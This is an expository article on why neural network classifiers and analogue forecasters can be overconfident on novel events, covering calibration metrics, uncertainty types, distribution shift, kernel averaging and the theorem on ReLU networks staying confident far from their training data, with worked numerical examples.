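# Overconfidence of neural predictors on novel events

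## Confidence, calibration and events without precedent

A neural predictor uses a neural network to estimate the outcome of a new case from the case's features. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. Most neural predictors also output a probability for their answer or for an event, and this probability is the predictor's confidence. A predictor is overconfident when its answers are right less often than its confidence implies.

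Overconfidence is easiest to notice when events repeat. If a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on a hundred mornings, we can check whether it rained on about ninety of them. We can't do this for a novel event, meaning one for which the training data contain no past case similar enough on the measured features to serve as a guide.

The outputs commonly take two forms. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with examples from machine maintenance. A classifier, which chooses from a list of options, may give a 90% probability that a bearing has a particular fault. A regression model, which predicts a quantity, may predict that the bearing will last another 120 ± 15 weeks, a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time.

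### From scores to probabilities

Inside a classifier, the last layer of the network produces one raw score for each option. This score, the logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set it out, the probability of option i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

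where zᵢ is the logit of option i and the sum runs over all the options. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Take three options with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, and division gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

Subtracting ten from every logit, which gives −6, −8 and −9, leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So if the logits measure how well a case fits each option, a case that fits one option badly and the others even worse can get the same 84.4% as a case that fits one option very well.

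### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, given by Guo and colleagues, 80 out of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Only a collection of predictions can be calibrated or miscalibrated, so a tester needs enough predictions at each level of confidence to compare that level with how often they are right.

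Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and its best possible value is zero. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Suppose 60 predictions out of 100 have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are correct, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 26 of them are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

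An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is also rather easy to achieve. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) points out that a constant forecast of the base rate, the overall frequency of each outcome, is enough. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance every day has an ECE of zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A second forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on the three wet days and a 10% chance on the seven dry ones. This forecaster picks the right outcome every day but has a worse ECE, 0.10, because the stated confidence is only 90%.

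Average calibration can hide overconfidence on novel events. Suppose a predictor assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. It is right on 931 of 980 familiar cases, or 95%, but on only 4 of 20 novel ones. Overall accuracy is 93.5% and the expected calibration error (ECE) is just 0.015, although confidence exceeds accuracy by 75 percentage points on the novel cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, similarly note that a patient wants to know how reliable a medical test result is in her own case, not just how reliable the test is on average.

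Guo and colleagues compared a small network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on the same photographs. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence ran well above its accuracy, though a one-parameter correction called temperature scaling usually removed much of the gap. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of network were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These comparisons used test photographs of the same sort as the training photographs, so they do not show how either generation of network behaves on novel events.

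A proper scoring rule is a better way to compare the two rain forecasters. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that a rule is proper when forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The most familiar example for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a 95% forecast scores 0.95² = 0.9025 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.16, so the bolder forecaster risks losing much more than they could gain. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.2725 from reporting 95%. Over the ten days of rain and sun, the constant forecaster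 averages 0.21 and the rival averages 0.01, so the better forecaster gets the lower penalty.

The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, the failed 60% forecast scores 0.92, the failed 95% forecast 3.00 and a failed 99.9% forecast 6.91, whereas the Brier score for a yes-or-no event never exceeds 1. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the logarithmic score as penalizing overconfidence severely and the Brier score as penalizing over- and underconfidence about equally. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

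For forecasts of a quantity, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. It adds up the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the value be at most x?", over all x. An equivalent formula is easier to compute by hand:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E stands for the average. A lower CRPS is better. Suppose a forecast gives a bearing equal chances of lasting 110 or 130 weeks, and the bearing fails at 120. Both possible values miss by 10, so the first term is 10. Two independent draws differ by 20 half the time and by 0 otherwise, an average of 10, so the second term is half of that, 5, and the CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5 weeks. If the bearing fails at 60 instead, the CRPS is 60 − 5 = 55. A much wider forecast, with equal chances of 60 or 180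 weeks, scores 30 in either case. A test set without surprises will therefore favour the narrow forecast, even though it scores much worse than the wide one when the bearing fails unexpectedly early.

### Chance and ignorance

A 50% forecast can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate them by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may answer 50% to both questions. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome itself, and watching more flips would not reduce it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which a dictionary would supply.

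Nobody can tell from the 50% alone which of the two it reflects, because it is an average over the hypotheses the person still considers possible. For the coin there is one hypothesis, that the coin is fair, and it gives heads a probability of 50%. For the word there are two equally credible hypotheses, one giving "head" a probability of 100% and the other 0%. The average is 50% in both cases, and someone who sees only the average can't recover how widely the hypotheses' probabilities were spread.

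How sure a forecaster is of her own probability estimate may not matter if she must answer at once and can do nothing else, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this. It matters when she has other options, such as declining to answer or gathering more information. They quote an example from Kull and Flach (2014), in which a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, yet very unsure of her estimate when she puts it at 20%, because she has too little data. She has good reason to gather more observations only in the second case.

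Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to ignorance) depends on how the problem is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. Part of the supposedly aleatoric uncertainty would then count as epistemic. Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) considers a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two models that completely contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it is defined by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain.

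Epistemic uncertainty is best understood as the uncertainty that more *relevant* data would reduce. Textbooks commonly describe it as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that this depends on where the data come from, which matters for novel events. Suppose every training case comes from region A, where outcomes are fair coin flips, while a hidden switch, set once at random, fixes the outcome of every case in region B. Another million cases from A carry no information about the switch, so the right forecast for a case from B stays at 50%. A single case from B reveals the outcome of all the others. If B cases occasionally appear in the training data, Young shows that the number of training cases needed is inversely proportional to their share, so a type of event that makes up one case in 10,000 requires roughly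 10,000 cases before a predictor can learn much about it. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its basic argument takes only a few lines of probability and is easy to check.

### Three kinds of novelty

Cases from region B are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different process than the training data. Such a difference is called distribution shift, and it can make an event novel in three ways.

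In covariate shift, a predictor receives unfamiliar inputs, but the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses socio-economic factors to make predictions about its customers, and whose customer base changes over time. A new customer may be older than any in the business's records, even though people of that age behave as they always have.

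In concept shift, the inputs look familiar but their relationship to the outcome has changed. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) cites consumer behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. A household with the same income and address as before starts to buy different things, so its past record is misleading even though every measured feature still matches.

A predictor can also be overconfident because the true outcome is not among its options. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs must divide 100% between the two even when the picture shows a fox. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes explicit that the softmax output is a conditional probability, the probability of a class *given that* the case belongs to one of the known classes. If there is only a 50% chance that the picture shows a cat or a dog, a reported 90% for "dog" amounts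 to a 45% chance that it shows a dog. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that forcing the probabilities to sum to one is reasonable only when the list of classes is exhaustive.

A monitor that uses only the inputs can detect only covariate shift. If the inputs arrive in the same proportions as before and only the rule linking them to outcomes has changed, anything the monitor computes will look the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in a test where only the rule changed and none of its outcome-free measures moved at all. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through. A detector that used only the inputs picked up covariate shift after 1,000 cases but missed every change of rule. Oda's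 own monitor, which also uses outcomes, caught the changes of rule, but delaying the outcomes by 1,000 cases delayed detection by the same amount.

A new kind of outcome often comes with unusual inputs; a fox, for example, looks different from a dog. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that classifiers tend to give lower softmax probabilities to unknown classes, but that networks still confidently assign unknown cases to known classes. Unusual inputs can show that they are unfamiliar, but they cannot show that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. If a new outcome follows familiar inputs, the inputs give no warning.

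Detecting that inputs are new does not establish whether the old rule still holds for them. Oda argues that the data cannot settle this when old and new inputs barely overlap, and that a monitor should then report the two sets as incomparable instead of declaring the rule intact.

### Forecasting by analogue

The pandemic disrupted the historical patterns on which many forecasts depended. In *A Conversation with Mike West* (Lopes and Ascolani, 2025), West, a statistician who was working with large consumer companies when it struck, recalls that models based entirely on historical data and pattern matching had little if any validity for the months ahead. This included forecasts of demand for individual products, such as one style of jeans or one bag of coffee. Supply chains and consumer behaviour had both changed in unprecedented ways. This is one practitioner's recollection, without error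 figures, but it illustrates a general hazard of forecasting from past data.

Nearest-analogue matching, the simplest kind of pattern matching, predicts that a case will turn out as the most similar past cases did. The forecaster chooses some features, uses them to measure the distance from the new case to every past case, and bases the forecast on the outcomes of the closest few. If nine of the ten closest past borrowers defaulted, the forecast probability of default is 90%. *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes a neural version. The network maps each case to a point, measures the distance from that point to the average point of each known class, and applies softmax to the negative distances, so that the nearest class gets the highest probability. Before classifying a case this way, the method uses a separate outlier score to check whether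 the case belongs to any known class.

The 90% from the ten borrowers measures how much they agree, not how closely they resemble the new borrower. This hardly matters in a familiar case, which has plenty of close matches. For a novel event, the ten closest cases may all be very different from it and still agree nine to one. Confidence should fall as the closest cases become less similar, but sometimes it does not.

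## How matching to the closest past case produces high confidence

A forecaster that averages past outcomes in a common way, giving more weight to similar cases, can become more confident as a new case moves away from every case on record. Two past cases with a single measured feature are enough to show this.

### A similarity-weighted average

The usual formula for this average is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which dates from 1964. Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, use it to estimate the probability that a new case x belongs to class c:

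p(c | x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) 1[cᵢ = c] / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a past case with a known class cᵢ. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar x is to xᵢ. The term 1[cᵢ = c] equals 1 for past cases in class c and 0 for the others. The numerator is therefore the total similarity of x to the past cases in class c, and the denominator is its total similarity to all past cases.

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one, but it also discards how similar the past cases are in absolute terms. If every similarity were a million times smaller, the probabilities would stay the same.

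A popular kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two cases measured in kernel widths. Suppose the records hold one case of class A, at 0 on some feature, and one case of class B, at 1, and the kernel has a width of 1. For a new case at x, the natural logarithm of the odds of B against A is

log-odds of B = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

Confidence in B is 0.5 halfway between the two past cases, as it should be. It rises to 0.73 at x = 1.5, 0.92 at x = 3 and 0.9999 at x = 10, even though the total similarity falls from 1.2 at x = 1.5 to about 10⁻¹⁸ at x = 10. A case at x = 10 is almost as far from B as from A (9 versus 10). But with a Gaussian kernel, confidence depends on the difference between the squared distances, 81 and 100, and that difference keeps growing as the case moves away.

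Distance on a feature that the past cases share has no effect on confidence. Suppose both past cases score 0 on a second feature, and the new case scores 1.5 on the first feature and 10 on the second. The second feature multiplies both similarities by exp(−50), this factor cancels, and confidence in B is still 0.73. If all past borrowers owed similar amounts, a new borrower who owed far more than any of them would get the same forecast as one who owed the usual amount.

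The figure of 0.9999 is correct if every case must belong to A or B, the classes are equally common, and each class scatters around its recorded case in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under those assumptions, a case at 10 is about 13,000 times more likely to come from B than from A. But such a case would be extremely rare in either class, so its appearance is a good reason to doubt the assumptions.

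### When confidence falls with distance

Adding a small constant to the formula brings confidence back down. Suppose the forecaster adds 0.05 to the weight of each class, or 0.1 in total. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary past case that is equally similar to every event and split evenly between A and B. The constant has little effect on events close to the real cases, but it outweighs those cases when an event is far from all of them.

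| Position of new case | Total Gaussian similarity | Confidence in B, Gaussian kernel | Same, with 0.1 added | Confidence in B, inverse-square weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With the constant of 0.1, confidence in B peaks at 0.80 near x = 2.4 and then declines. The constant's value is arbitrary. It equals the similarity of a case about 2.1 widths away, so a forecaster who picks it is choosing how distant a past case can be before it has little influence on the forecast.

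The last column replaces the Gaussian kernel with weights of 1/d², which fall off much more slowly. At x = 10 the two weights are 1/100 and 1/81, and farther out they become practically equal. Confidence then drifts back to the class frequencies, here 50% each. With three A cases and one B case, confidence in B would drift to 25%. The kernel exp(−d) decays at a rate between these two, and confidence in B stays at 0.73 for every x above 1. Whether analogue forecasting produces high confidence far from the data therefore depends on how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Widening a Gaussian kernel only moves the high confidence farther out. With a width of 3, confidence is 0.74 at x = 10 but reaches 0.996 by x = 50.

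As with the ten borrowers earlier, a vote among a fixed number of neighbours measures only their agreement, so five neighbours who all defaulted give default a probability of 100% at any distance. Weighting the votes by distance doesn't help, because one outcome still has all the weight. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary vote for each outcome, which lowers the probability to 6/7, or 86%, but it is still the same at every distance.

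Murali and colleagues keep the total weight and use it to limit how far the estimated probability can be from the true one. When the total is below 1, halving it doubles the part of their error bound that reflects scarce data. At a total of 10⁻¹⁸, the bound would be too wide to guarantee anything. Their main analysis also uses kernels that equal exactly zero beyond a set distance, so the estimate for a remote enough case is zero divided by zero, and the case gets no probability. The bound assumes that all cases come from the same distribution and that the forecaster knows either how fast the class probabilities can change or how far apart the classes lie. It can reveal a lack of nearby cases, as density-based novelty scores also do, but it doesn't protect against a change in the rule that linked past cases to their classes.

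### Why good analogues are scarce

In the example, we had to move a case ten widths away to make it remote. When many features matter, most cases are already remote from all the others. Suppose a past case matches on a feature if it falls within a range that holds a tenth of all cases. Out of 1,000 past cases, about 100 match on one feature, and only about one matches on three independent features. Finding a match on ten would take about ten billion past cases. Real features are usually correlated, which makes matches easier to find, but the number of cases required still grows exponentially with the number of independent features.

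Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality, and Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, describe it as the primary limitation of Nadaraya-Watson estimation. It can also inflate confidence. For example, a forecaster might have one A case, one B case and a new case, all drawn at random from the same population. Each case has 100 independent features, and each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The features therefore carry no information about the class, but with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the log-odds between A and B have a standard deviation of √300, or about 17. In roughly four draws out of five, the forecaster is more than 99% confident in one of the classes. A width of 10 would bring most of these forecasts close to 50%. A forecaster who tunes the width on past cases may therefore avoid the false confidence, but will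 still lack good analogues for the new case.

Close past cases can be very scarce in weather data. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of atmospheric data, from 1963 to 1967, at three pressure levels for analogues, or pairs of nearly identical states. He wanted to study how fast forecast errors grow by treating one state in a pair as the other plus a small error. According to the thesis *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, he compared over 400,000 pairs of states from the same season in different years and found no truly good analogues. The difference within the best pair was more than half the average difference. Even the smallest differences grew by nearly 10% a day, which would double them in about a week.

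More years of data would hardly have helped. Van den Dool's 1994 paper *Searching for analogs, how long must we wait?* estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two flow patterns that match to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. Matches are much easier to find over a small area, or when only two or three broad features of the flow have to agree.

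The US government's climate website cites this estimate in *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article about forecasting El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. The article says analogue forecasts are weak mainly because they lack close enough past cases. It adds that any method of selecting cases ignores some relevant information, and that small differences in the ocean and atmosphere often grow quickly. The six analogues in its example led to widely different outcomes, so a forecaster who looked at all six would have no reason to be confident.

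### Two economic shocks

Economic forecasters have had some success with imperfect analogues. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises*, tested nearest-neighbour forecasts on 13 monthly US series, including inflation, unemployment and industrial production. Their data began in 1959 and their test forecasts in 1990. For each forecast, they searched for the earlier runs of months that most resembled the latest run. They averaged the errors a standard linear model had made just after those earlier runs and added that average to the model's current forecast.

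Matching on the level of each series beat the linear model one month ahead on ten of the 13 series, and the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level for four of them. The largest gains often came during the Great Recession of 2007–2009, for which most of the matches came from the recessions of the early 1980s and a few from 1975. Earlier recessions were therefore useful for forecasting industrial production, at least one month ahead, even in a crisis that seemed unprecedented.

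Payroll employment was harder to forecast. It fell by around 900,000 in the worst month, by far the largest drop in the data. The nearest-neighbour forecasts were closer than the linear ones but still too optimistic. A plain average of past outcomes can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong's method avoids this limit by correcting a linear forecast, but the corrections came from milder recessions and were too small. The method did worse than the linear model on real hourly earnings during the recession. Earnings had behaved differently in each earlier recession, and this time they grew strongly after inflation collapsed in late 2008. The study compares errors in single-number forecasts, so it shows that analogues can improve accuracy but not whether anyone should have been confident in them.

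The best recent defence of analogies concerns the surge in US inflation in 2021. Consumer prices rose at an average annualized rate of 6.93% that year, while forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, even though the panel could update them during the year. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) attributes the underestimates more to the data than to the models. His simple time-series model, fitted to every month from 1960 to 2020, forecast 3.52% because most of those months came from decades of low and stable inflation. Five machine-learning models, including a neural network, had far more economic data, but their forecasts averaged only 3.00%.

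Stevanović then used the 1970s as an analogue. Like the months after the pandemic, that decade combined disrupted supply, rising energy prices and loose monetary policy. In his most successful version, he calculated the errors the simple model would have made in predicting inflation for the 12 months from February 1978 and added them to its forecast for 2021. The result was 6.83%, almost exactly right. Refitting the model to 1973–1980 alone gave 6.19%, and weighting all past months by how closely their oil-price growth resembled that of December 2020 gave 7.82%.

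Some of this success may come from hindsight, because a forecaster who knows what happened in 2021 can easily pick an analogue that fits. Stevanović writes that he used the 1970s analogy in May 2021 and produced forecasts far above any others then available. If so, the idea did not come from hindsight, but inflation was already rising by then, and the study's forecasts use only data up to December 2020. He also argues that the warning signs were visible by that December, citing a Federal Reserve index of supply-chain pressure. But the New York Fed introduced that index only in January 2022, so a forecaster would have had to infer supply-chain pressure from other data.

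The choice of the 1970s is more robust than the choice of February 1978. When Stevanović refitted the model to 56 different windows from the 1970s and early 1980s, 34 of them gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, well above 3.52%. The version that uses past forecast errors is much more sensitive to the starting date. Starting dates from September 1977 to April 1979 lead to forecasts between 6% and 8%, but dates in 1974 and 1975 lead to forecasts of negative inflation, because a recession was then pulling inflation down. An average over all 96 starting months from 1973 to 1980 gives 5.00%, which closes less than half the gap between the simple model and the outcome. Results also vary with the software, as two implementations of the refitted model gave 6.19% and 7.69% for the same window.

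The 6.83% forecast was also nearly perfect in large part because monthly errors cancelled out. The monthly forecasts were 8.28% for August, when inflation was 3.41%, and 4.65% for October, when it was 11.51%. Over the year, the monthly forecasts missed by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the simple model and 2.1 after refitting to 1973–1980. When Stevanović applied the same 1978 correction to producer prices for all commodities, the forecast was 8.53% and the actual figure was 18.54%.

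Stevanović also tested the method on an earlier surge. Using only data up to December 1978 and the forecast errors of 1973, it predicted 12.92% inflation for 1979. Actual inflation was 12.45%, and the simple model, which uses no analogue, predicted 8.00%. The version with oil-price weights did worse than the simple model, predicting 7.71%, because oil prices were not yet rising quickly enough to identify 1973 as a match. This test is useful because the analogue predates the forecast, but we already know that inflation soared in 1979 too. Neither test shows how often a forecaster who used the 1970s as a precedent would have predicted a surge that never came. Stevanović says that the method worked because 2021 did resemble the 1970s, and he leaves a systematic way of choosing the precedent to future work. The tests are strong evidence that a useful analogue existed, but much weaker evidence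 that a forecaster could have known in advance which one to trust.

### Attention and trained networks

Attention, the operation with which language models combine information from different parts of a text, is closely related to Nadaraya-Watson averaging. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) has a section explaining attention through Nadaraya-Watson regression. Each position in the text supplies two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The position being processed also supplies a third list, the query. The model multiplies the query q and each key k entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score, q·k. It then applies softmax to the scores, usually after scaling them, and uses the resulting weights to average the values.

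The link to the Gaussian kernel takes one line of algebra:

exp(−|q − k|²/2) = exp(q·k) × exp(−|q|²/2) × exp(−|k|²/2)

The factor that contains only q is the same for every key, so it cancels when we divide by the total. If all the keys have the same length |k|, the last factor cancels too, and unscaled attention weights are exactly Gaussian Nadaraya-Watson weights. The keys in the earlier example, 0 and 1, have different lengths, so for a query at x the log-odds would be x instead of x − 0.5. Standard attention weights add up to one, however poor the best match is.

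Attention otherwise differs from matching to past cases. The keys come from the input text, not a stock of past cases, and the values are internal quantities, not known outcomes. Training also shapes the queries, keys and values, and a language model passes the averaged values through many more layers before a final softmax produces its probabilities. An attention weight near 100% therefore doesn't imply a confident forecast.

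Some networks do average over past cases directly. Card and colleagues replaced the usual softmax layer with a Nadaraya-Watson average over the training cases. The network first maps each case to a short list of numbers, which eases the curse of dimensionality, and a Gaussian kernel measures the similarity between these lists. Their classifier still divides by the total weight, so a case far from all the training cases can get high confidence. They therefore also report credibility, which is low when the new case looks atypical compared with a held-out set of cases, even under the answer that fits it best. A measure of how atypical a case is that used only the predicted probability would rate our case at x = 10 as perfectly typical, since its probability is 0.9999. Card and colleagues propose a measure that uses the distances themselves.

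An ordinary network keeps no list of past cases to consult, but it is possible to rewrite its output as if it did. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, prove that the output of certain trained classifiers has the form

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training cases, the aᵢ are fixed weights and b is the output before training. The result covers networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, with the usual loss function for classification. The network must also start out giving the same output for every input, which is easy to arrange by setting the last layer to zero. Two cases are similar under this kernel if the parameter changes that affect the output for one also affect the output for the other, added up over the whole of training.

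This weighted sum is not divided by total similarity, so it avoids the cancellation in the two-case example, where dividing one tiny similarity by another produced high confidence. If the similarities faded to zero far from the training data, the output would return to b, which gives every class the same probability, as the constant of 0.1 did in the earlier example. But Bell and colleagues plot a small three-class example in which confidence is high in regions far from any training point. They conclude that the learned kernel depends on where the cases lie as well as on how far apart they are. Similarity in a trained network can therefore be large even far from the data. For networks built from ReLUs, a common component, a theorem shows that confidence can approach 100% as an input moves away from the data.

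## Why neural networks can stay confident far from their training data

A standard classifier's confidence rises with a case's distance from the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes are equally probable, and doesn't take into account the case's distance from the training data. This rarely causes trouble for familiar cases, but a novel case can be far from both the data and the boundary, and the classifier will then be confident about it even though it is unlike anything in the training data.

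The simplest neural classifier, which has no hidden layers, becomes more confident as an input moves away from its decision boundary, even if the input also moves away from the training data. For two classes, its log-odds are w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The boundary is where the log-odds equal zero, and elsewhere their size is the distance to the boundary times the length of w. Suppose a lender's model takes a borrower's age and the ratio of their debt to their annual income, and learns log-odds of default of 2 × debt ratio − 6, with no weight on age. All past borrowers owed between one and five times their income. The model gives a borrower who owes five times their income a 98% probability of default, and one who owes 20 times their income almost exactly 100%. It gives a 110-year-old who owes three times their income a 50%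 probability, although no past borrower was close to that age.

The near-certainty about the borrower who owes 20 years' income may be justified, since heavier debt plausibly makes default more likely. But that confidence depends on the trend continuing well beyond debts of five years' income, and no past case shows that it does.

Hidden layers bend the decision boundary, but confidence still tends to rise with distance from it. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) plots the confidence of an ordinary network trained on a small two-dimensional dataset. Confidence is high everywhere except very close to the boundary, even in regions with no data.

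### The ReLU theorem

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this overconfidence is not limited to small examples. A ReLU is the function max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies this function.

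Such a network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, every step is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the network's output is also a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For example, max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x) equals 2 − x below 1, stays at 1 between 1 and 2, and equals x − 1 above 2. With many features, the switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region the logits are Vx + a, where V is a table of growth rates with one row per class and a is a list of constants.

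Multiplying all the features of any case x by a growing number t moves the point tx along a straight ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so a straight line can't leave it and come back. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

From then on, each logit is a straight-line function of t. The fastest-growing logit exceeds the others by a steadily increasing margin, so the softmax probability of its class tends to 100%.

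Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.3t + 1 for the first class and 0.1t + 2 for the second. Their difference is 0.2t − 1, which is zero at t = 5, so confidence in the first class is 0.5 there. Confidence rises to 0.95 at t = 20, where the difference is 3, and to 0.9999 at t = 50, where the difference is 9. The constants 1 and 2 affect only where the first class overtakes the second.

Temperature scaling often repairs calibration on familiar cases, but with it confidence still approaches 1, only at larger t. It divides all the logits by the same number. If that number is 10, confidence drops to 0.71 at t = 50 but is back above 0.9999 at t = 500.

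### Conditions and reach

The theorem covers networks made of piecewise linear parts, including the fully connected, convolutional and residual layers common in image classifiers, as long as the units are ReLUs or a close variant. It also requires that no two classes have identical growth rates in V. This condition fails if the hidden units feeding the last layer all output zero, because the logits are then constant. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for a normally trained network, though they don't prove that training satisfies it. Even when the condition holds, two classes can tie for fastest growth in a few exceptional directions, so the theorem applies to "almost any" input rather than every input.

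The theorem also requires features that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the smallest factor by which they had to multiply images of random noise to get 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, more than 98% of the noise images still got over 95% confidence. Networks can therefore give high confidence to meaningless inputs with valid pixel values, although nobody would come across these particular images by chance.

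Many forecasting variables have no such limit. Debts, prices and river levels can exceed anything on record, and time always does. The proof works for a ray from any starting point, even if only one feature grows along it, provided the logits grow at different rates in that direction. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the result to models that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a date. Using synthetic and real data, it reports that predictions can reach their limiting distribution within a few years of the last observed time, which is soon enough to matter to a doctor.

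The theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard size for each input and so keeps the logits from growing without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points this out and adds that batch normalization doesn't have the same effect, because it controls the size of the logits only on the training set. The exception matters because language models generally use layer normalization or something similar. But a limit on the logits doesn't guarantee modest confidence. If the largest possible difference between two logits is 9, confidence can still reach 0.9999 and stay there.

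Some classifiers do lose confidence with distance from their training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of Gaussian similarities to the training cases. Far from the data, all the similarities fade to zero, so the logits become equal and so do the class probabilities. For example, if there are two classes and the absolute differences between their weights sum to 10, confidence stays below 51% for any case more than 3.6 Gaussian widths from its nearest training case. An ordinary network can also be written as a sum of similarities, as the previous section showed, but its learned similarities need not fade with distance.

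### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on noise. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized confident predictions on them. For CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. But a search among slight variations of the noise images still found predictions with an average confidence of 98.5%. A stronger version of the method runs that search during training and penalizes the variation that produces the highest confidence, which reduced that average to 11.2%.

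The stronger version also reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs from other classes, stayed at 76.4%. Noise training helps with inputs that look very different from the training data, but may do nothing for new kinds of object in familiar-looking photographs. It also doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data, because the theorem still applies. The median multiple needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and didn't change for CIFAR-100.

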